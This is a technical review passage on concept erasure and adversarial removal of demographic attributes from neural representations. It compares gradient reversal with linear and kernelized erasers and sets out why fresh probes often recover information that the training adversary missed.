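Even when the class means are equal, a linear probe can classify better than chance. The definition of guardedness concerns convex losses, but people usually judge probes by accuracy. In the four-point example, the linear rule "guess class 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" misclassifies only (−1, −1), so it is right 75% of the time. In the second example, guessing class 1 when h is greater than 1.57 is right 62% of the time.

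These rules don't contradict the theorem, because they do badly on any convex loss. Take the scores s = a(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which follow the 75% rule for any positive a. The three correctly classified points have scores of size a, and the misclassified point has a score of size 3a. The average cross-entropy is 0.997 with a = 1 and 0.697 with a = 0.1. Both exceed 0.693 because the one large mistake adds more loss than the three correct answers remove.

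*Convergent Evolution* (2026), a paper on how language models represent numbers, infers from equal class means that no linear probe can distinguish the classes better than chance. This holds for a probe trained to the minimum of a convex loss, which gives every example the same score, but not for linear probes in general, as the 75% rule shows.

The gap between loss and accuracy can be much wider. Suppose 99% of class 1 sits at h = 1 and the remaining 1% at −99, while 99% of class 0 sits at −1 and the remaining 1% at 99. Both means are 0, so h linearly guards the class, yet the sign of h gives the right answer 99% of the time. The means are equal only because of a few extreme examples, and a linear probe trained without those outliers would predict the class almost perfectly.

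*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) also separates loss from accuracy. It describes a probe that always gives the correct class a probability slightly above one half, so its accuracy is perfect but its loss is close to ln 2. Scaling up the probe's weights would lower its loss towards zero, so this example shows the weakness of one undertrained probe. The example with outliers is more serious because no linear probe can lower the loss in that case.

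Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of class 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen example of class 0, counting ties as half. He and colleagues note that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. If class 1 has scores of 1, 1 and −2 and class 0 always scores 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67. However, when the class means are equal, a linear probe trained to the optimum of a strictly convex loss gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on the training data is exactly 0.5.

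An adversary with a single hidden unit can do better than a linear one on the four-point example. If the unit computes tanh(10(h₁ + h₂ − 1)), its output is close to 1 for the point (1, 1) and close to −1 for the other three. The tanh caps the score of the misclassified point, so that error no longer outweighs the correct answers. With suitable output weights, the adversary's loss falls to about 0.48, and the encoder gets a gradient again. The equal-means theorem therefore does not limit what adversaries with hidden layers can remove, though whether they learn such patterns in practice depends on training.

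The theorem also applies only to the distribution used to compute the averages, so class means that coincide on the training data will usually differ a little on new data. He and colleagues derive that, after erasure by *LEACE*'s formula, the squared gap on new data grows with the ratio of coordinates to fitting examples. With 300 coordinates of unit variance and 10,000 examples split evenly between two classes, the gap would be about 0.35 standard deviations. If the classes are normal, a linear probe with the right direction could then reach about 57% accuracy.

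### Labels from a linear classifier can expose a guarded attribute

Ravfogel and colleagues show that even when h linearly guards the author's group, the predicted labels of a linear classifier trained on h for another task can reveal information about the group if the classifier has more than two labels. They write that earlier papers, including some of their own, had implied otherwise.

Their counterexample has four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, and the four-point example fits it. Let a classifier have four labels, with one linear score for each:

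- Label A scores h₁ + h₂.
- Label B scores −h₁ + h₂.
- Label C scores −h₁ − h₂.
- Label D scores h₁ − h₂.

At the point (1, 1) the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier outputs A. Each of the other points also gets its own label. Labels A and C correspond to class 1, and B and D to class 0, so a second linear classifier given only the label can recover the attribute perfectly.

The four scores satisfy the theorem, since each one averages 0 in both classes. The information becomes available when the classifier takes the nonlinear step of picking the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of a binary attribute, some multiclass linear classifier assigns labels that reveal the attribute almost completely.

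For a classifier with two labels, they prove the opposite, but under the strong assumption that probes for the attribute may output only two probabilities, such as 0.75 and 0.25. Any such probe that reads the label is equivalent to one that reads h directly, so these probes can't predict the attribute better from the label than from h.

The assumption rules out cases like the four-point example, where h linearly guards the class in the ordinary sense but a probe with two outputs can still use the 75% rule. A two-label classifier that applies this rule gives its first label to half of class 1 and none of class 0. Anyone who sees the labels can lower the cross-entropy on the attribute from 0.693 to 0.48. Ordinary linear guardedness is therefore not enough to protect even a two-label classifier's labels.

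A guarantee based on accuracy does carry over. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, then the label frequencies in the two classes differ by at most 4ε in total. The four-point example reaches this limit, because its best linear rule beats chance by 0.25 and the frequency of each of the two labels differs by 0.5 between the classes, for a total of 1.

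They tested these results on BERT's representations of short biographies, with gender as a binary attribute. They used a linear post-hoc eraser instead of gradient reversal, and linear probes then scored at most 2% above the majority guess. For 15 random pairs of professions, classifiers trained to distinguish the two revealed little about gender. But when they trained multiclass linear classifiers specifically to expose gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it.

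The multiclass result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the first classifier no longer predicts professions and the two classifiers together amount to a nonlinear probe with four to eight hidden units. The experiment shows that some labels can make the first classifier reveal the removed information, but a classifier trained on many real professions might reveal much less.

### The optimum when every part is linear

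The equal-means theorem concerns a linear adversary and holds for any encoder. If the encoder and the task predictor are linear too, we can calculate the best outcome of the whole game. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) does this for squared error. Its objective is equivalent to L_y − λL_z, with the task predictor and the adversary both optimal for each encoder.

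The objective is hard to optimise even in this simple form. Suppose one coordinate of h is εr, where r is some combination of the inputs. If the encoder halves ε, the best adversary doubles its weight on that coordinate and does exactly as well as before. Its loss stays the same until ε reaches 0, then jumps. So a perfectly trained linear adversary provides no gradient towards shrinking the coordinate, although one that lags behind the encoder does. Sadeghi and colleagues prove that the objective is neither convex nor differentiable. They also point out that a linear encoder must reduce the number of dimensions to remove anything, since otherwise the adversary can learn to invert it.

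Only the set of directions the encoder keeps matters, and this makes an exact solution possible. Let c_z be the vector of covariances between the inputs and the attribute, and c_y the same for the task. Assume for simplicity that the inputs have unit variance and do not correlate with each other. Keeping a direction u of length 1 then changes the objective by

λ(u·c_z)² − (u·c_y)²

The first term penalizes the encoder for helping the adversary, and the second rewards it for helping the task. The best encoder keeps the eigenvectors of λc_z c_zᵀ − c_y c_yᵀ that have negative eigenvalues, which are independent directions where the second term is larger than the first.

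Suppose there are two inputs, and c_z and c_y have equal lengths and are 60° apart. The best encoder then keeps a single direction. The table gives that direction's angle from c_z and the share of the linear signal that remains. A share of 100% means a linear predictor does as well with h as with the original inputs.

| Lambda | Angle from c_z | Attribute signal kept | Task signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
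| 0 | 60° | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 75° | 6.7% | 93% |
| 9 | 87.4° | 0.2% | 79% |
| No limit | 90° | 0% | 75% |

The representation linearly guards the attribute only in the last row, where the direction is perpendicular to c_z. At any finite lambda, some linear signal remains even though all the players are optimal. The adversary's loss falls short of its maximum by the square of the remaining covariance, so removing the last small part of that covariance barely raises the adversary's loss, while the task loss increases in proportion to the change in angle. If c_y and c_z are perpendicular, the encoder can remove all the linear signal without increasing the task loss.

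In this solution, the adversary's highest possible squared error is the variance of the attribute, which is the error of a constant guess. This agrees with the equal-means theorem.

Gradient reversal normally uses cross-entropy, for which an exact solution is harder to find. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which the encoder may only delete directions from finished representations. They proved that deleting the covariance direction is the best choice for squared error, but found no formula for cross-entropy. When the sole aim is to defeat the adversary, the equal-means theorem provides that formula. Deleting the direction between the two class means makes the means equal, which raises the cross-entropy to its maximum.

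### Whether gradient training reaches the optimum

Sadeghi and colleagues compared their exact solution with simultaneous gradient training on artificial data. Each example had a shape (the task) and a colour (the attribute). The inputs came from four overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each combination of shape and colour. They then trained new linear probes to predict each property.

When the objective ignored the task entirely, every method reduced the fresh colour probe's accuracy to 50%, which is chance. When the objective put little weight on the adversary, gradient training did about as well as the exact linear solution. At intermediate weights, gradient training gave a worse trade-off between hiding the colour and predicting the shape. The paper attributes the good results at low weights to the objective being nearly convex there.

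Another experiment used images from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories. The task was to predict the broad category, with the exact class as the attribute to be removed. Gradient training was highly unstable on most of the datasets and often settled in poor local optima, despite repeated attempts with other settings and optimisers.

*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021), a later paper from the same group, attributes part of the problem to adversaries that lag behind the encoder. It replaces the trained adversary with one computed exactly by a formula for each batch. The encoder is still a deep network, and its gradient passes through the formula. The adversary uses a Gaussian kernel, so it is not linear in h and can draw curved boundaries.

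The test used credit records of 1,000 people, with age group as the attribute to remove. After ordinary gradient training against an adversary with a hidden layer, a fresh linear probe predicted age group with 87.1% accuracy, about the same as the 87.0% from the raw data. With the exact adversary, the probe's accuracy was 80.1%, slightly below the 81% from random guessing. Both methods had almost the same accuracy on the main task, predicting creditworthiness. Gradient training seems to have left even the linear information in place here, though the dataset is small and the 87.1% result had a standard deviation of 5.7 points over five runs.

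Gradient training did much better on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task was to detect smiles while hiding gender, which was almost independent of smiling. Both the adversary and the fresh probe had hidden layers. Every method hid gender completely without lowering accuracy on smiles. Sadeghi and colleagues also tried to hide smiling while detecting high cheekbones, where the two attributes had a correlation of 0.45. In that test, gradient training covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs and varied widely between runs.

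## Why an adversary at chance does not prove removal

An adversary's accuracy near chance, which can be read off during training, does not prove that the attribute has gone. Elazar and Goldberg also trained a fresh probe, and it predicted attributes that the adversary could not. They point out that an earlier paper on private text representations, by Li, Baldwin and Cohn, reported only the adversary's accuracy.

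### The same classifier trained again

The encoder is an LSTM, a network that updates a list of 300 numbers as it reads each word of a tweet. The representation h is the list after the last word. The task classifier, the adversary and the fresh probe each have one hidden layer of 300 tanh units, so none of them is linear.

Besides sentiment, Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the user names. For this task they also used a second collection of tweets, written by 436 people. Annotators had worked out each person's gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over) from online profiles. All the data was balanced, so guessing scores 50%.

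With λ = 1, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% early in training and fluctuated around that level until the end. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder, trained a new probe on the same training tweets and tested it on the same 10,000 development tweets. The last column of the table is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Main task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Fresh probe accuracy after gradient reversal | Adversary's distance from 50% |
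|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 1.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 3.9 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 0.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 0.4 |

Gradient reversal eliminated 59% of the leakage about race from the sentiment encoder and 39% from the mention encoder. It eliminated only 22% of the leakage about age and 16% of the leakage about gender, although the adversary was closest to chance on those two attributes. Main-task accuracy fell by two to three points in three of the four experiments and barely changed in the fourth.

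The probe in these tests was trained on the same tweets as the encoder, which had learned to remove the attribute from them. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst possible scenario for an attacker. When they trained the probe on 166,000 new tweets from the same collection, its accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment encoder's representations rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

### How an identical design can do better

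For any given encoder, the adversary's loss is an upper limit on the lowest loss that a probe of its design could reach:

lowest possible loss ≤ adversary's current loss

On balanced data, a constant guess has a loss of 0.693, so the lowest loss a probe can reach is at most 0.693. An adversary with a loss of 0.693 gives the same upper bound, so it adds nothing to what we knew before training it. The encoder's updates raise the adversary's loss, but they need not raise the lowest possible loss. The two losses are equal only if the adversary is the best probe of its kind for the current encoder.

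A fresh probe's loss is an upper limit too, so a fresh probe that fails doesn't prove removal either. But a probe that scores 56% on tweets it wasn't trained on shows that h contains at least enough information to reach that accuracy.

Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had plenty of training steps. With 32 tweets in a batch, one pass through the training data takes about 5,200 updates, so the adversary made about 260,000 in 50 passes. But the encoder was changing at the same time, in the direction that made the adversary worse, so most of those updates fitted the adversary to earlier versions of the encoder. The fresh probe makes all its updates on one fixed set of vectors and can continue until its loss stops falling. If the probe is linear, cross-entropy is convex in its weights, so suitable training approaches the best loss from any starting point. A probe with a hidden layer has no such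 guarantee, but it still benefits from training on fixed vectors.

A linear example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two coordinates of h contain information about the author's group. Tweets from group 1 scatter around a point 0.25 from the origin, tweets from group 0 scatter around the opposite point, and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear probe with b = 0 then has accuracy

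Φ(0.25 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the line from the centre of group 0 to the centre of group 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that points along the line is right 59.9% of the time. At 60° to the line it is right 55.0% of the time, and at 90° only 50%. An adversary at 90° therefore looks completely beaten while a fresh probe could reach almost 60%.

This line keeps turning during training, so an adversary that lags behind can stay at a large angle to it for a long time, even though the distance between the centres hardly shrinks.

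In the experiment on credit records by Sadeghi and colleagues, a fresh linear probe could recover age group after ordinary gradient training but not after training with an exactly computed adversary, which fits this explanation. But the exact adversary also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lag.

### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

The adversary may also be too small. *SISER* (2026), which describes a system for recognising emotion in speech regardless of the speaker, attributes incomplete removal in earlier work partly to shallow adversaries, whose limited capacity lets some information about the speaker go undetected.

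Elazar and Goldberg tested this idea by enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, while keeping the fresh probe at 300. They also tried values of lambda from 0.5 to 5, and groups of two, three or five adversaries. The table gives the fresh probe's accuracy for the best setting of each kind. The race results are for the sentiment encoder, and the gender and age results are for the mention encoders.

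| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger hidden layer | 56.2% (5,000 units) | 55.4% (8,000 units) | 54.3% (500 units) |
| Best other lambda | 56.8% (λ = 0.5) | 54.9% (λ = 1.5) | 53.2% (λ = 5) |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Larger adversaries were not reliably better. None of them helped with race, and for age the fresh probe scored about 60% with the two largest, slightly above the 59.4% it scored with no adversary. Limited capacity may well matter in some networks, but it can't explain most of the gap here.

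Raising λ also had an uneven effect. The fresh probe's accuracy for race rose to 60.2% with λ = 3, and the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing with λ = 5.

Each adversary in a group started from different random weights and had its own gradient-reversal layer, so the encoder had to raise all their losses at once. Elazar and Goldberg hoped that different adversaries would pick up different features of the text, so that a change that defeated one would not necessarily defeat the rest. For race, two adversaries did worse than one, at 57.4%, but five gave the best result, 54.8%.

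Five identical adversaries would have produced the same total gradient as one adversary with λ = 5, a setting at which the model could not learn the sentiment task. The differences between the five adversaries therefore seem to have mattered. Training was still fragile, since sentiment accuracy with five adversaries stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the model could not learn the main task at all.

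The improvement from 56.0% to 54.8% is also small. Elazar and Goldberg compared more than a dozen settings on the same 10,000 development tweets. Choosing the lowest of many noisy scores makes the chosen setting look somewhat better than it is. Combining the methods, for example by using groups of larger adversaries, gave no further improvement.

They tried several other changes that might have reduced the adversary's lag. They restarted its weights every few passes, and trained it for a while before sending its gradient to the encoder. They also added hidden layers and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. None of these beat the other methods. Training the adversary first helps only until the encoder starts to change, and a restarted adversary has to relearn everything while the encoder keeps changing. These results suggest that helping the adversary occasionally is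 not enough, but they don't test an adversary that stays close to its optimum throughout training.

The gap was larger when race and sentiment were correlated, with 80% of the tweets with one sentiment coming from one group and 80% of those with the other sentiment coming from the other group. Elazar and Goldberg still trained and tested the fresh probe on balanced data, so that it could not succeed just by predicting sentiment. It scored 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with the standard one and 58.6% with five. Larger adversaries again gave worse results, with the probe scoring between 63.8% and 69.4%.

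### Where the information remained

Elazar and Goldberg also considered overfitting. In their talk on the paper, they describe how an encoder might memorise its training tweets and remove the attribute only from those. The adversary would then be at chance in training, but a probe would still recover the attribute from new tweets.

To check for overfitting, they trained the fresh probe on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested it on the remaining 10%. If the encoder had fully removed the attribute from its representations of those tweets, the probe would have scored about 50%. Its scores ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race in the mention encoder. The attribute was therefore still readable in tweets the encoder had trained on, so overfitting can't be the main cause.

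Elazar and Goldberg next tested which part of the encoder was responsible. An LSTM encoder consists of a table that assigns a vector to each word and a recurrent layer that combines these vectors. They swapped these parts between an encoder trained without an adversary and one trained with five, then trained a new probe for race on each combination.

| | Word vectors trained without an adversary | Word vectors trained with five adversaries |
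|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer trained without an adversary | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent layer trained with five adversaries | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Changing the recurrent layer affected leakage much more than changing the word vectors, so they concluded that most of the leakage came from the recurrent layer. The combinations still predicted sentiment about as well as the original encoders, which suggests that the parts still worked when combined. But the comparison is rough, because leakage was highest when the unprotected recurrent layer was combined with the protected word vectors, which would not happen if each part added its own share of leakage.

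The word vectors also contributed. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times from different random weights and looked for tweets to which at least nine of the ten fresh probes gave the same label. They found 946, and that label was correct for 776. Some contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", which are informative but not among the most obvious signs of dialect.

They suspected that rare words had received too few updates for the adversary to remove their associations. Words in tweets that the probes consistently labelled correctly were rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which the probes split evenly, and the difference was highly significant. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because unusual dialect spellings would be both rare and informative even if every word had received plenty of updates.

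### New authors and other kinds of text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, dispute how much the gender and age results mean. They point out that a probe can exploit very different kinds of patterns. A phrase such as "as a mother" indicates gender in almost any context. The word "bling" may suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Other patterns are accidents of a finite sample.

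They repeated the mention experiments with the original design, so the adversary again had a hidden layer. This time they set aside 10,000 tweets by people who had written none of the training tweets. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to other collections of text. The table gives the probes' accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Text used for testing | Age, no adversary | Age, gradient reversal | Gender, no adversary | Gender, gradient reversal |
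|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

The probes did little better than guessing outside the original collection, except when predicting age on blogs. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage consists of spurious correlations in one small sample, and that it would not bias the model's decisions on new text. They also showed 28 people the tweets that the probes had labelled most confidently by gender, and the participants could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

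The poor transfer does not show that gradient reversal worked, because the probes trained without an adversary transferred just as poorly. For age, their accuracy fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% or less elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues accept this and say their results do not settle whether adversarial training is a good way to remove bias.

Poor transfer shows only that the pattern learned from one set of tweets doesn't predict gender or age in the other texts. h may still contain information about these attributes in some other pattern. To find out, one would have to train a new probe on representations of the blogs or reviews. Someone who already had labels for a few authors could do that, like the hospital in the chest X-ray example.

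The closest test of the original claim uses new authors from the original collection, and both probes stayed above 50% on it after gradient reversal. Even this evidence is weaker than 10,000 tweets would suggest, because tweets by the same author resemble each other. The whole collection has about 170,000 tweets by 436 people, so if each person contributed equally, the test tweets came from only about 25 authors. A few authors whose tweets are unusually easy or hard to classify could move the score by several points.

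Elazar and Goldberg's 59.7% on unseen tweets was for predicting race from the sentiment encoder, and Barrett and colleagues tested neither race nor sentiment. The race labels closely follow dialect, so the signal is likely to recur across many authors. The labels come from a collection of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, an average of about 21 each, so a probe is less able to succeed by recognising individuals.

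But the 166,000 unseen tweets came from that same collection and had labels from the same model. Elazar and Goldberg don't report keeping tweet authors separate or make clear whether they also trained the probe on some of the new tweets. Their result is good evidence that race remained readable in further tweets of the same kind, but it is not evidence about blogs or reviews. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the evidence of leakage is stronger for race than for gender or age.

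### Language inference, speech and medicine

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues found the same gap in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019). Their task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the dataset they used, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" often occur in contradictions. A model that sees only the hypothesis is right about 69% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing.

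They used gradient reversal to try to make the correct label unreadable from the hypothesis's representation alone. They do not specify in the main text how many layers the adversary had. By the end of training, the adversary performed poorly, and accuracy on the full task had fallen only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis encoder did almost as well as a model trained from the start on hypotheses alone.

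A classifier trained on an encoder with random weights reached 63.3%. The word vectors came from an earlier model and stayed fixed during training, so they could pass much of the information through even an untrained network. A classifier can therefore recover an attribute that the encoder never learned to represent.

A second method, which paired hypotheses with randomly chosen premises and reversed the gradient for those pairs, could push the new classifier's score below the random encoder's. But it lowered accuracy on the main task far more, to 78.3% even in the best version.

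In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) examined whether a phone could send representations to a server for transcription without revealing who was speaking. Their adversary was large, with three recurrent layers, and had to identify the speaker from among 251. After training with gradient reversal, they froze the encoder and trained the adversary for five more passes so that it could catch up. The adversary then identified the speaker in 2.5% of the recordings, compared with 46.3% when the encoder was trained only to transcribe.

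They then used a separate speaker-recognition system, trained on the encoder's output, to judge whether recordings came from the same person. The 29 people in this test were not among the training speakers. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means less privacy. The rate fell from 23.1% to 19.6% after gradient reversal, so unseen speakers became slightly easier to recognise.

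With only 29 speakers, that change may partly be chance, but there was no sign of the large gain in privacy that the adversary's score suggested. The two results may differ partly because the recognition system was a better probe. It also had a different task from the adversary's. An encoder can learn to confuse 251 particular voices without removing the features that distinguish voices in general. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the limited number of training speakers may have contributed.

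More recent studies report similar gaps. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict mouse age from gene activity, and used gradient reversal to remove information about sex, tissue, measurement platform and source dataset from its representation. The adversary had several hidden layers and made five updates in each training step, while the encoder made two adversarial updates.

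The adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the true attributes, but logistic regression, a linear probe, still recovered considerable information about them from the finished representation. The probe's accuracy mostly declined as the adversarial loss received more weight, though not steadily. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that the attributes were correlated with age. Low capacity is unlikely to explain why the adversary missed information that a linear probe can read, because a network with wide hidden layers can closely approximate a linear boundary. Five updates were probably too few to bring the adversary near its optimum after each change to the encoder.

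In *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, Hafsati and Loughzali (2026) trained a network to predict when a listener in a meeting will say something like "mm-hm". The network worked better for listeners it had heard in training, so they used gradient reversal to remove the listener's identity. The adversary was a classifier over 146 listeners and an "unknown" category, and the main text does not specify its layers. Even with λ = 1, a newly trained probe still identified the listener at 80 times the chance rate. Stronger removal made the main task worse.

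A large drop in leakage can make incomplete removal look like success. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to remove age and sex from representations of chest CT scans. They do not say whether they used a gradient-reversal layer or how many layers the adversary had. They describe the information as effectively eliminated, but a new linear classifier still predicted sex with 64.7% accuracy on patients who were not in the training data, down from 99.4%. Its AUROC was 0.669 (chance is 0.5). The average error in predicting age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years.

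### What a sound test requires

The tester should train each fresh probe until its loss on validation data stops falling. At least one probe should have the same design as the adversary, since the encoder trained against that kind of classifier. A linear probe is also worth training because it takes little compute and was enough to expose the leakage in the mouse study. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin-lesion images, fits two linear classifiers and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns.

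A tester who uses several probes should choose the best one on validation data and report its score on separate test data. Picking the probe with the highest test score would overstate the leakage, and picking the encoder with the lowest score would understate it. In their X-ray and face-image experiments on post-hoc erasure, He and colleagues follow this rule.

They also fit the eraser (or, for gradient reversal, the encoder) on one set of people, train the probes on another and measure leakage on a third. This separation prevents a probe from succeeding by identifying individuals whose attributes were in its training data. If the purpose is privacy, and an attacker could obtain labels for a new kind of data, the tester should also train a new probe on that data instead of only applying an old one.

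Several comparisons help to interpret the result:

- The same probe on an encoder trained without an adversary shows how much gradient reversal removed.
- The same probe on an encoder with random weights shows how much information passes through without any training.
- A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new data. If it does better, something is wrong with the test.
- A probe given the true label as an extra input should score close to 100%. If it does not, the probe or its training is faulty.

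*Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (2026), a study of particle-collider data, uses the last two checks. A probe for five equally likely data sources scored 24.7% on one of the study's representations, 20.0% with shuffled labels, and 100% with the true source added. The perfect score rules out a broken probe, but it doesn't show that the probe would detect a faint or complicated pattern, because an added label is about the easiest pattern to find.

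The test set must also be large enough to reveal the leakage in question. With n independent examples and two balanced groups, a probe that guesses at random has an accuracy within about 98/√n percentage points of 50% in 95% of tests. This margin is about 1 point for 10,000 examples and 5 points for 400, so a test with 400 examples could easily miss leakage of the size that Elazar and Goldberg found. If each person contributes many examples, the number of people matters more than the number of examples. Adversarial training also varies from run to run, so one should train several encoders from different random starting weights and test each.

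The tester should report main-task accuracy alongside leakage. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every input leaks nothing but is useless, and too large a lambda can produce an encoder close to this. The tester should also report the probe's loss as part of the leakage, because a probe with chance accuracy can still have a loss well below the chance level.

Measuring the fairness of a model's outputs cannot replace training a new probe on its representation. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* compared the scores its model gave men and women. When the biographies still contained names and pronouns, gradient reversal made the two score distributions more similar for all nine text encoders tested. The study also trained gender classifiers on the original text representations, but not on the representation that gradient reversal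 produced. Its results therefore support a claim about the scores, but do not show how much information about gender a new probe could read from that representation.

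## Attributes that remain readable to nonlinear probes

The most direct way to test what survives a linear adversary is to train an encoder against one by gradient reversal, then train a nonlinear probe on the finished representation. Such experiments are probably uncommon, because most published adversaries have a hidden layer. Ajakan and colleagues used a linear adversary but measured only transfer between kinds of product review. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti also used one, but in their experiments on artificial data, the fresh probes were linear too.

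The closest evidence comes from applying nonlinear probes after post-hoc linear erasure. These experiments keep the encoder fixed, whereas gradient reversal trains it and might also happen to discard nonlinear traces of the attribute. The experiments therefore measure how much nonlinear information ordinary representations contain, which may differ from how much gradient reversal would leave.

### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

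*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) compared four erasers on three kinds of data. Two are linear. INLP, from *Null It Out*, repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction. R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trains a projection that deletes directions against a linear adversary, so it is closer to gradient reversal than INLP is. The other two, kernelized erasure and gradient-based projection, are nonlinear.

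The word data consists of GloVe vectors, which represent words based on which other words appear near them, with labels for whether each word leans male or female. The biographies come from Bias in Bios, where the main task is predicting a person's profession. The tweets have the same kind of dialect-based race labels as Elazar and Goldberg's. For the words, the fresh probes were two support vector machines (SVMs), one linear and one with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. For the biographies and tweets, the probe was a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. Guessing is about 50% accurate on the words and 54% on the biographies.

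| Representation and attribute | Probe | No erasure | INLP | R-LACE | Kernelized | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words, gender | Linear SVM | 100 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| GloVe words, gender | Gaussian SVM | 100 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 69.9 |
| Biographies in BERT, gender | Network | 99.3 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 97.4 | 69.7 |
| Biographies in RoBERTa, gender | Network | 97.3 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 65.7 |
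| Biographies in fine-tuned BERT, gender | Network | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 65.5 |
| Tweets in DeepMoji, race | Network | 75.7 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 73.6 | 56.5 |

On the word vectors after R-LACE, a linear probe scored 53.8% and a Gaussian probe scored 92.5%, so nearly all the remaining gender information was nonlinear. The biography figures are harder to interpret because Iskander and colleagues did not train a linear probe on the biographies, and some of the 98.6% may come from linear information that R-LACE missed.

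Linear erasure had a larger effect on the tweets, where it lowered the network's accuracy by about 14 points. How much information remains after erasure evidently depends on the representation, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

### Guarding against one kernel

A natural next step is to give the adversary curved boundaries while keeping the mathematics of the linear case. A kernel makes this possible. It is a formula for the similarity of two vectors that equals the dot product of two longer lists of features computed from them. For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel (a·b + 1)² corresponds to six features. Apart from constant factors, they are

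1, h₁, h₂, h₁², h₂² and h₁h₂

A linear probe on features that include the product of two coordinates of the representation h is a nonlinear probe on h. If that product determines the attribute, the probe can predict the attribute from that feature alone.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to extend R-LACE. An eraser deletes one direction from the features, and a linear adversary tries to predict the attribute from what remains. The eraser and adversary take alternating gradient steps. Because a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, the paper approximates each kernel with 1,024 features.

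This produces altered features, but later layers take an ordinary vector h as input. A network with two hidden layers therefore learns to output a new h whose features resemble the altered ones, and all the fresh probes read this new h.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from GloVe vectors. Before removal, probes with every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After removal, the researchers trained probes with the same kernel and settings as the eraser, then probes of other kinds. In the last four columns, any polynomial or Gaussian probe that shares the eraser's kernel uses different settings. All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over several eraser settings.

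| Eraser's kernel | Probe with same kernel and settings | Linear probe | Polynomial probe | Gaussian probe | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 54 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 55 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 59 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 61 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 65 | 98 | 93 | 97 |

The top row is the closest available result to the missing gradient-reversal experiment. Training an eraser against a linear adversary reduced a newly trained linear probe's score to 54%, but a small network still scored 97%.

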